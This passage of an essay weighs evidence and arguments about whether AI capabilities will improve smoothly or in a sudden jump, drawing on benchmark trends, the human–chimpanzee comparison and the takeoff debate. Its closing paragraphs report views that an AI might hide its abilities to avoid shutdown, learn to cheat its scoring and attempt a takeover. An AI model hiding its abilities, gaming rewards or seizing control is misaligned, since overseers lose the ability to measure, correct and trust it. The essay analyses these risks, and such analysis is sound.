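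The second-largest dimension in Epoch AI's data slightly favours the contingent explanation. It separates models that are good at operating software but weak at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, which fits the company's focus on programming agents at the time. If that work had improved a single underlying ability, Claude should have become exceptional at maths as well. Epoch AI regards this as weak evidence, and the dimension was borderline significant.

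In a contingent world, AI could still improve at almost everything for years, but only while developers kept funding each improvement. A breakthrough in one domain would do little to improve the others.

### Expert mathematics and poor judgment

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version.

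Models are much worse at judging research than at mathematics. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With so few pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five percentage points, so these results do not show that models' judgment has got worse, but it clearly has not kept up with their mathematics.

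METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found similar weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 borderline on the design task, whereas every model had been clearly below the required standard a year earlier.

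In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, although two of them had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability.

Training methods probably explain much of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in maths and much of programming, but nobody can quickly check whether a research proposal is good.

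The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call such a profile "strange intelligence", meaning one that is far better than people at some things, far worse at others, and liable to make mistakes that few people would make. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argue that reducing it to a single number requires arbitrary choices. For example, a model might score 95 at maths and 55 at judgment, while a person scores 40 and 80. If both tests count equally, the model averages 75 and the person 60. If judgment counts three times as much as maths, the person averages 70 and the model 65.

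On this view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score proves whether a system has general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans also have an odd mix of abilities. We learn languages easily but struggle with abstract logic and can hold very little in working memory.

Strange intelligence is compatible with a general factor, because the factor comes from comparing models with one another and the strangeness from comparing them with people. If every model were 40 points better at maths than at judgment, and stronger models were better at both, one dimension would explain all the variation between models, yet none of them would resemble a person. The weights given to maths and judgment in an overall score would hardly affect how models rank against each other, but they could decide whether a model outranks a human. Models could also pass human level in maths years before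 they passed it in judgment, even if both abilities rose together.

### How long a task a model can finish

Test scores track progress poorly over many years because models reach full marks and researchers have to switch to harder tests. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), models seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with individual steps.

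METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
2. It gives a model six attempts at each task.
3. It fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
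4. The model's *time horizon* is the human time at which the curve passes 50%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

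The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours by November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, but with very different horizons. In 2025, it estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. If the horizons in two domains both double every four months, but one is 50 times shorter, that domain will reach any given level almost two years after the other.

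Horizons also seem much shorter for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. As Faisal reports, this was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. METR's tasks have clear instructions and need little background knowledge, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

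### Acceleration or a step

A trend can depart from its past course through a step up or an acceleration. Suppose the time horizon is one hour and has been doubling every seven months. A step might quadruple the horizon at once without changing the doubling time. An acceleration might instead halve the doubling time, starting from the same one-hour horizon. The table gives the horizon in hours.

| Months later | Old trend | Step | Acceleration |
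|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 14 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 21 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| 28 | 16 | 64 | 256 |

A single measurement after 14 months would not show whether the horizon had followed the step or the acceleration. The step immediately puts the horizon 14 months ahead of the earlier trend, and that lead never grows. The acceleration begins without a jump but eventually takes the horizon much further.

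METR's record looks more like acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Greenblatt also noted that training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced very large jumps.

Individual models sometimes seem to jump ahead of the trend. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon rose from about five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 with Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. That put Opus 4.6 about half a year ahead of the trend if horizons had been doubling every six and a half months, but less than three months ahead if they had been doubling every four. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours,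 so there may have been no jump.

Measuring AI ability by time horizon can create apparent jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. Models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of their progress in those years may be an artefact of the measure. The later acceleration happened at horizons above 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain it.

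The time humans take to complete each task is another source of error. METR (2026) had measured this time for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the set it introduced in January. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in these times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizon of any one model.

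A general index of ability has a less natural scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, which gives each model an ability score and each test a difficulty. A test's difficulty is roughly the ability at which a model scores 50%. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point on such an index depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ. A different scale could make steady progress look like acceleration. It could also make a true step look larger or smaller, but it could not remove the step.

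Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight trend lines on four measures, judging each by how well it predicted later results. On three of these measures (Epoch's general index, METR's time horizons and a set of maths tests), the best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted well, so the jump is less certain than the acceleration.

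The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. Models had only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not trained them for these conditions. The other three measures mostly cover maths and programming, so Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

More recent data from OpenAI show a sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They fitted two straight lines that meet, so their analysis can detect a change in speed but not a sudden jump. If OpenAI started spending much more on training each model, loss could also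 have fallen faster without any break in the usual relation between training budget and loss.

Anthropic's progress could have jumped once and then continued at a faster rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the forum user dprkay replotted the data and suggested a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's analysis counts against a jump alone, but dprkay thinks a jump followed by faster progress fits the data well.

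### Reasoning models and ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 76%. At the earlier rate of five percentage points every four years, that 71-point rise would have taken about 57 years.

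The jump looks much smaller when we compare o3 with the best earlier system of any kind. The best score from systems built specially for the puzzles rose from 33% in 2023 to 55.5% in 2024. At that rate, closing the 20-point gap to o3's score would take about 11 months. The comparison is rough, because o3 faced a different set of hidden puzzles and cost far more to run. But it shows that o3 was only a modest advance in the best ARC-AGI score, even though it was a huge jump for general-purpose language models.

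The gain also carried over poorly to harder puzzles of the same kind. On ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, o3 scored less than 5%. Newer models passed 50% that December.

### The mathematical results of 2026

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science that Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

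This is a large jump compared with the human record. The Riemann hypothesis was one of seven Millennium Prize Problems announced in 2000, and mathematicians solved only one of the seven in the next 25 years. AI had previously solved no problems this famous, so AI Impacts' method cannot measure the size of the jump relative to AI's own record.

The mathematical results look less sudden when viewed alongside AI's scores on maths tests. The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 19% in November and 31% in January 2026, well before GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the revised version. Because a proof fails if any step is wrong, a steady gain in reliability could produce a burst of complete proofs.

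Publishing the results together also made them look more sudden. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, who surveyed young mathematicians in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), note that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on October 6. Its models may have found them at different times.

If these results came from crossing a general threshold, models should have become much better at judging research at about the same time. But when Wang repeated the TASTE test a month after the Unique Games proof, none of the three newer models did clearly better than guessing.

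## From apes and humans to a sudden jump in AI

AI's record so far doesn't contain a jump that raised every ability at once. Some researchers expect one anyway, because they think something similar happened to human ancestors. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees in most domains.
2. Human and chimpanzee brains differ only slightly.
3. A small change to a mind can therefore bring a large gain in most domains.
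4. AI developers will eventually make a change like this.

If the argument is right, there could be a very fast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative ability.

### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky was already using the comparison in 2008, in *Surprised by Brains*. He imagines two observers who have watched life evolve and now see the first humans start to talk. One predicts that humans will design complex machines while chimpanzees fall far behind. The other objects that chimpanzees share 95% of their genome with humans, so they should be 95% as good at exchanging ideas. The first observer can only suggest possible reasons for a larger gap. Learning might build on itself during childhood, like compound interest, or a single missing part might stop the whole mind from working.

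A reader asked how this was more than a surface analogy. Yudkowsky agreed that it was a surface analogy and said that the debate would have ended if it had proved anything. He wanted to show that a forecast about AI could sound absurd and still be true, because the truth about humans would once have sounded absurd too.

He made a firmer claim in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he inferred from human evolution that minds able to redesign themselves on purpose should improve much faster than brains did under natural selection. Natural selection only keeps random changes that happen to help, yet he saw no sign that each improvement in the human line took ten times as long as the one before.

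On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie. A model three or four times larger might be enough to cross one, or it might take an entirely different design and a decade of research. Their main conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, doesn't require a threshold, because AI that keeps improving will surpass people eventually. A threshold would mainly reduce how much warning people get. They compare waiting for clear signs to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the Moon.

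### Individual ability and collective achievement

Humans clearly achieve more than chimpanzees, but intelligence alone may not explain why. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that leopards kill chimpanzees even though chimpanzees are cleverer. Its author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal controls its surroundings, which makes humans a sample of one. Even if humans have crossed a divide that other animals have not, that doesn't show that another lies between humans and AI.

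The writer David Chapman, quoted in the discussion, adds that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. That goes too far, since people had fire and spears and had spread across several continents long before they farmed. But most of the difference in power is recent, and individual brains have probably changed little in that time.

AI Impacts suggests that humans may have succeeded because innovations such as language made groups vastly more intelligent, rather than because individual minds became vastly better. Yudkowsky considered this possibility in 2013. If humans gained most of their advantage when they began to pool knowledge, a species may be able to make that gain only once, in which case an AI that already has the pooled knowledge could not repeat it.

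He answered that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People can't transfer a skill directly from one brain to another, whereas an AI can copy itself along with everything it has learned. He acknowledged the obvious reply that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what one knows might matter more than going from 1% to 99%. In response, he cited the printing press, which only improved the sharing of knowledge among people who could already write. The gains that followed it still seem to have been larger than those from writing itself.

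The printing press is a reasonable example of a large second gain, but the gain was not sudden, since the Industrial Revolution began about three centuries after Gutenberg.

### How small the difference in brains is

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares two steps in primate evolution. A chimpanzee has roughly four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has roughly four times as many as a chimpanzee. Only the second step led to mathematics and spaceships. Either it crossed a threshold that the first did not, or something other than the number of neurons made the difference.

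Yudkowsky's 2013 paper favours the view that human brains work differently from those of other apes and are not just larger. *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, had a brain about a quarter the size of ours. He argues that if enlarging that brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would have done so much sooner, because organs can change size quickly.

This makes it harder to say that the two brains differ only slightly. Researchers can measure the difference in size, but nobody has a comparable measure of the difference in design. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that the difference in design must be fairly small because natural selection adds genes slowly. If humans gained so many domains in so little time, a modest number of genetic changes must have been enough. That is a good argument against a separate set of new genes for every human skill. But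 a modest number could still mean hundreds of changes, each with a small effect, in which case no single change would have brought a large general gain.

Yudkowsky also argues that better brain design made additional brain tissue more worthwhile for human ancestors, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with fewer neurons, and extra thinking had little value, evolution should have shrunk the brain to save energy. Instead, human ancestors' brains grew. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, this shows that the returns on brain size did not fall sharply, but it is little evidence of how large they were.

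AI Impacts raises a problem with applying this to computers. If more hardware brings unusually large gains, developers will buy a lot of it early. By the time AI reaches a given level, it will already be running on very large computers, so no cheap increase in size will be left to cause a jump.

The comparison also depends on how evolutionary time translates into years of AI research. Alexander matches them by their share of each history. Humans and chimpanzees have had about seven million years to diverge, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since the mid-1950s is about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, but it shows how a process that took millions of years in evolution could seem sudden in AI.

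### What evolution was selecting for

In his best-known reply, from 2018, Paul Christiano accepts that human abilities rose quickly but denies that AI would follow the same path. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for living as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or culture, so simple changes that would have helped with these may have gone unused for a long time. Passing on knowledge also benefits the group more than the individual, and selection acts mainly on individuals. Once selection began to favor such abilities, they could improve fast. AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along, so they should adopt such changes as soon as they can.

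Alexander compares evolution to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had pursued profit from the start would not have had so much to gain from this change.

In 2021, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are limited because their intelligence isn't general, regardless of what evolution was selecting for. Human ancestors evolved to chip handaxes and outwit one another, and the same brains could later design nuclear power stations. He concluded that some minds gain a wide range of new abilities from a small change, and that AI developers might find such a mind. He also complained that Christiano had shown only that circumstances differ, not that progress in AI would be smooth.

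That complaint is fair, but in the same reply Yudkowsky conceded that generality should grow along a somewhat different curve when developers aim for it, and that GPT-3 was already more general, though shallower, than an animal at a similar stage. The human example therefore shows that a highly general mind is possible, but not that developers will reach one in a single step. The exchange persuaded Alexander that the ape comparison deserves little weight.

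### Whether developers would miss something simple

Ngo breaks Christiano's argument into two claims. He puts roughly 50% on the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% on the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be roughly 15%.

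That figure probably understates Christiano's case. Progress can be mostly smooth even if developers miss some improvements, as long as they don't miss a very large one for long. Ngo himself called the argument plausible but far from fully convincing, and said that writing the post moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

He also considers why other species have so little culture:

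| Explanation | Ngo's probability that it matters most | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without better general and social skills | 40% | A jump, if the usefulness of culture rises abruptly once those skills are good enough |
| Evolution did not select directly for cultural skills | 45% | Smoother progress, because developers do select for useful abilities |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | A jump, if some abilities become easy to add once others are in place |

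Developers have overlooked good ideas before. Ngo cites the long neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early kind in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Researchers don't fully understand modern networks, because most of the detailed design comes from training, and this makes a major improvement easier to miss. If they find one late, when computers are much more powerful, it could have a larger effect than if they had found it earlier.

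Ngo, however, notes that an animal has to do everything for itself to survive, while people can make up for whatever an AI lacks. A program that writes good code but plans badly is still worth paying for. The economic value of AI can therefore rise fairly steadily even if some abilities develop late.

Even a real jump might not leave one developer far ahead. In the comments on *Surprised by Brains*, the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that chimpanzees could not acquire the mutations that helped humans, so humans kept the whole advantage. Among people, useful inventions spread by imitation and communication. An AI developer would need some barrier, such as secrecy, to keep its advantage.

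### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts starts from the rarity of large jumps in technology in general. It then reviews the reasons people have given for expecting AI to be an exception. None of them convinced its researchers, though they call the question open. Besides the comparison with apes, these reasons include:

- **Copying.** Once a developer has one human-level AI, it can run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software. A new audio player also spreads to many computers, but it replaces a player that was only slightly worse.
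- **A simple secret.** If intelligence depends on one simple method, a single discovery could supply it. But people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps.
- **Uneven skills.** A self-driving car that is safe enough to replace a human driver may already be far better than people at noticing bicycles. The first such cars could then bring a jump in bicycle safety. AI Impacts answers that people can usually combine a new technology with human work before it can replace them.
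- **A high starting point.** The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, with no series of tiny aeroplanes before it. A new kind of AI might likewise start out with a large effect on the world. AI Impacts replies that important effects usually show up in some broader measure that was already rising, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

Yudkowsky prefers other precedents, which suggest that a system can have nearly all the parts of its successor but almost none of its effect. He says that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas was handling 10% as many transactions a year before Bitcoin, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed.

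Both sides can find examples because they are comparing different things. AI Impacts looks mostly at measures that were already improving, while Yudkowsky's examples are the first working versions of something new. In 2008, human-level AI would have been a first working version. Today's models already do much useful work, and researchers track their progress on many measures, so AI Impacts' comparison has become more relevant. Yudkowsky's comparison would become more relevant again if a very different kind of AI replaced current models.

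### Models that start with human culture

If culture explains most of the human advantage, AI has already had its equivalent of the jump. Early humans had little culture to learn from, so being good at learning from it brought little benefit, and culture grew slowly because few people were good at adding to it. As culture and these abilities grew, each could help the other grow further. Language models skipped this slow stage because they trained on a vast body of human writing from the start.

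The AI researcher Quintin Pope makes a related argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* Genes pass on very little of what an animal learns, so most of it used to be lost when the animal died. Once humans could pass on their learning, they could use a vast resource that had been going to waste. Pope puts this resource at roughly a factor of a billion, and he doubts that AI research has a similar one still untapped.

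Developers waste some effort by training each model from scratch, but the waste is small because each model uses much more computation than the last. If each uses four times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used only a third as much as the newest. Recovering all that work would therefore add a third to its training computation.

A model that already has access to human culture could still suddenly get better at using it. After being trained on engineering texts for years, for example, it might quite suddenly become able to carry out a whole project, perhaps because it had learned to detect its own mistakes. The cultural account allows for this, but the jump would be in the model's skill rather than its access to culture, so the human example would no longer be the reason to expect it.

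### From an ordinary person to von Neumann

Another version of the argument compares ordinary people with geniuses from the same society. They share much the same culture, so culture explains less of the difference between them.

In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky draws a line that runs from a mouse to a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and then Albert Einstein. He puts the two people almost side by side because their brains have the same parts and differ only in details. An AI that matched the village idiot might soon match Einstein. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram, he told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right. Yudkowsky later used the example of the mathematician John von Neumann, who achieved far more than twice as much as an average scientist, apparently without a brain twice as large.

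The history of games is the best evidence against a quick jump from ordinary to outstanding performance. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts (2020) later put the whole range, from beginner to superhuman, at about 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Go took more than 30 years. AI improved much faster at recognising objects in photographs, going from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years.

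The blog post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses a possible explanation for why AI took so long to cross the range of human ability if human brains are so alike. People may differ partly because of harmful mutations. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but adding a random part won't necessarily make it better. Small differences between brains may therefore be poor evidence of how hard it is to improve a good brain. The post suggests that this is probably not the whole explanation, since the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

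The dates also depend on how much effort researchers put in. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, notes that one version of the Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to better than the best in roughly 25 hours of training. But progress within a single training run can look misleadingly quick. He estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take about 30 to 300 times as much computation if developers designed a suitable system for each level. A well-funded developer could close that substantial gap much faster than the researchers who worked on Go in the 1990s.

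### What each account of humans implies for AI

People who agree that humans are exceptional can still disagree about AI, because each explanation of the human advantage leads to a different forecast.

| What set humans apart | What it suggests for AI | Why the forecast could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A new mechanism for reasoning about roles and relations | A jump when a network first acquires the mechanism | Networks have already learned a simple version, which did not make them good at analogy in general |
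| Grammar | No further jump, because models have already mastered it | Grammar may have mattered mainly because it let people share knowledge |
| Culture | No jump from gaining human culture, which models had from the start | Models could begin to build up and share knowledge of their own |
| Greater general capacity | Broad gains as models grow, with different tasks crossing thresholds at different times | More computing power may not have the same effect as more brain capacity |
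| Abilities that reinforce one another | Accelerating progress, which could run away if the links are strong enough | Nobody has measured how strong the links are |
| Many separate changes | Uneven progress, with a separate forecast for each ability | One method of training could improve several abilities together |
| General intelligence that is all or nothing | A jump in every domain at once | Nobody has shown that minds have this property |

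Human exceptionalism gives a direct reason to expect a sudden, general jump in AI only if it came from a new mechanism or if intelligence is all-or-nothing. Someone who thinks it came from culture or gradual growth in capacity needs another reason to expect a jump.

### A missing piece

One such reason, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, is that AI may still lack lasting memory or the ability to keep learning. If developers added what is missing, its other abilities might suddenly work much better together.

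This fits both the mathematics of tasks with many steps, where one unreliable step can make the whole task fail, and the cultural account. When a model solves a problem for one user, its other copies don't automatically learn the solution. If every copy could learn from all the others, AI would start to build up its own culture, and millions of copies could contribute at once.

How sudden the change would be depends on whether partial memory is useful. A memory that keeps half of what matters is better than none, and AI agents can already write notes for themselves. Developers can also train new models on records of what earlier ones did. Lasting memory therefore seems likely to arrive in stages, although one later stage could matter much more than the others.

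### A new method modelled on the brain

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that the jump could come from a different kind of AI. He thinks the brain's cortex runs a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet worked out, while language models get most of their ability from imitating people. He expects that once a system based on the brain's method can do anything impressive that language models can't, researchers would need at most about 30 more person-years to make it surpass humans in essentially everything.

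Byrnes argues that a slower transition would require a bottleneck that lets the new method do impressive things but then keeps it below superhuman level through hundreds of person-years of work. He can't think of a plausible one, and adds that researchers who got stuck could consult about 100,000 papers on how the brain works. He grants that very profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive years after they first became possible, but points to exceptions such as Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases.

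Greenblatt replied that developers would have a weaker version of the method first, and would probably combine it with language models. He added that early versions would waste computing power, so the first successes would need huge computers, and matching the brain's efficiency would take time. He also noted that today's language models took years of research to reach their current ability, even though their core is simple enough to explain in about 30 pages.

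Other commenters disagreed about what evolution implies. One argued that evolution builds only on changes that help immediately, so the brain's method probably consists of many parts that are each useful alone. Another answered that people copying a finished design might not add the parts in the order they evolved. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place.

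Byrnes's forecast therefore depends on the brain's method being simple and on partial versions of it being almost useless. Evidence that the method is simple doesn't establish that partial versions are almost useless.

### AI that improves AI

The remaining route to very fast progress is for AI to do AI research. Yudkowsky illustrates it with computer chips, whose performance doubled about every 18 months while humans designed them. In his example, researchers who run on the chips take over the design work and think faster as the chips improve. If each doubling requires the same amount of research, the first takes 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on. The whole series adds up to 36 months, at which point the chips would be infinitely fast. Physical limits would prevent this, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer the example as a literal forecast.

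The result changes completely if each doubling is harder than the one before:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first three doublings | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5 | Runaway growth within 36 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 18, 13.5, 10.1 | Runaway growth within 72 months |
| Twice as much | 18, 18, 18 | Steady growth |
| Three times as much | 18, 27, 40.5 | Slowing growth |

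When Yudkowsky put a version of this argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001, Kurzweil suggested that the work might get harder at the same rate as the researchers got better, as in the third row. Yudkowsky thought that would be a strange coincidence. He expects a self-improving AI to either stall or break through, with only a narrow range in between.

Research also needs experiments, and faster thinking doesn't speed those up. Physicists would still have to wait for particle accelerators. Yudkowsky replies that most laboratories close at night so their staff can sleep, which suggests that human thought is usually the scarcer resource. In AI research, the scarce resource may be computers to run experiments on, and cleverer researchers would then help less than the table implies.

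AI Impacts adds that feedback loops are common but very rarely grow fast enough to dominate everything else. It also notes that self-improvement would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order but thinks the interval could be a month or less, because a small change near the critical point makes a large difference, as in nuclear fission.

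### Continuous progress that is still very fast

Much of the debate about jumps is between people who all expect extremely fast change by ordinary standards. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Growth would therefore reach about 19% a year before it reached 100%. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

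Yudkowsky doubts that the economy would give even this much warning. Regulations could delay useful products such as self-driving cars, and an AI that expected people to shut it down could hide its abilities. He expects fairly normal economic growth until AI suddenly takes over, even if the underlying technology improves smoothly.

The researcher Tom Davidson modelled a continuous takeoff in more detail. According to Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Alexander compares this to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

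Christiano thinks a continuous takeoff could still be dangerous. In 2018, he warned that even a slow takeoff would last only a few years, so people could easily fail to prepare in time. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to cheat the scoring. That could happen whether or not their abilities improve in a jump.
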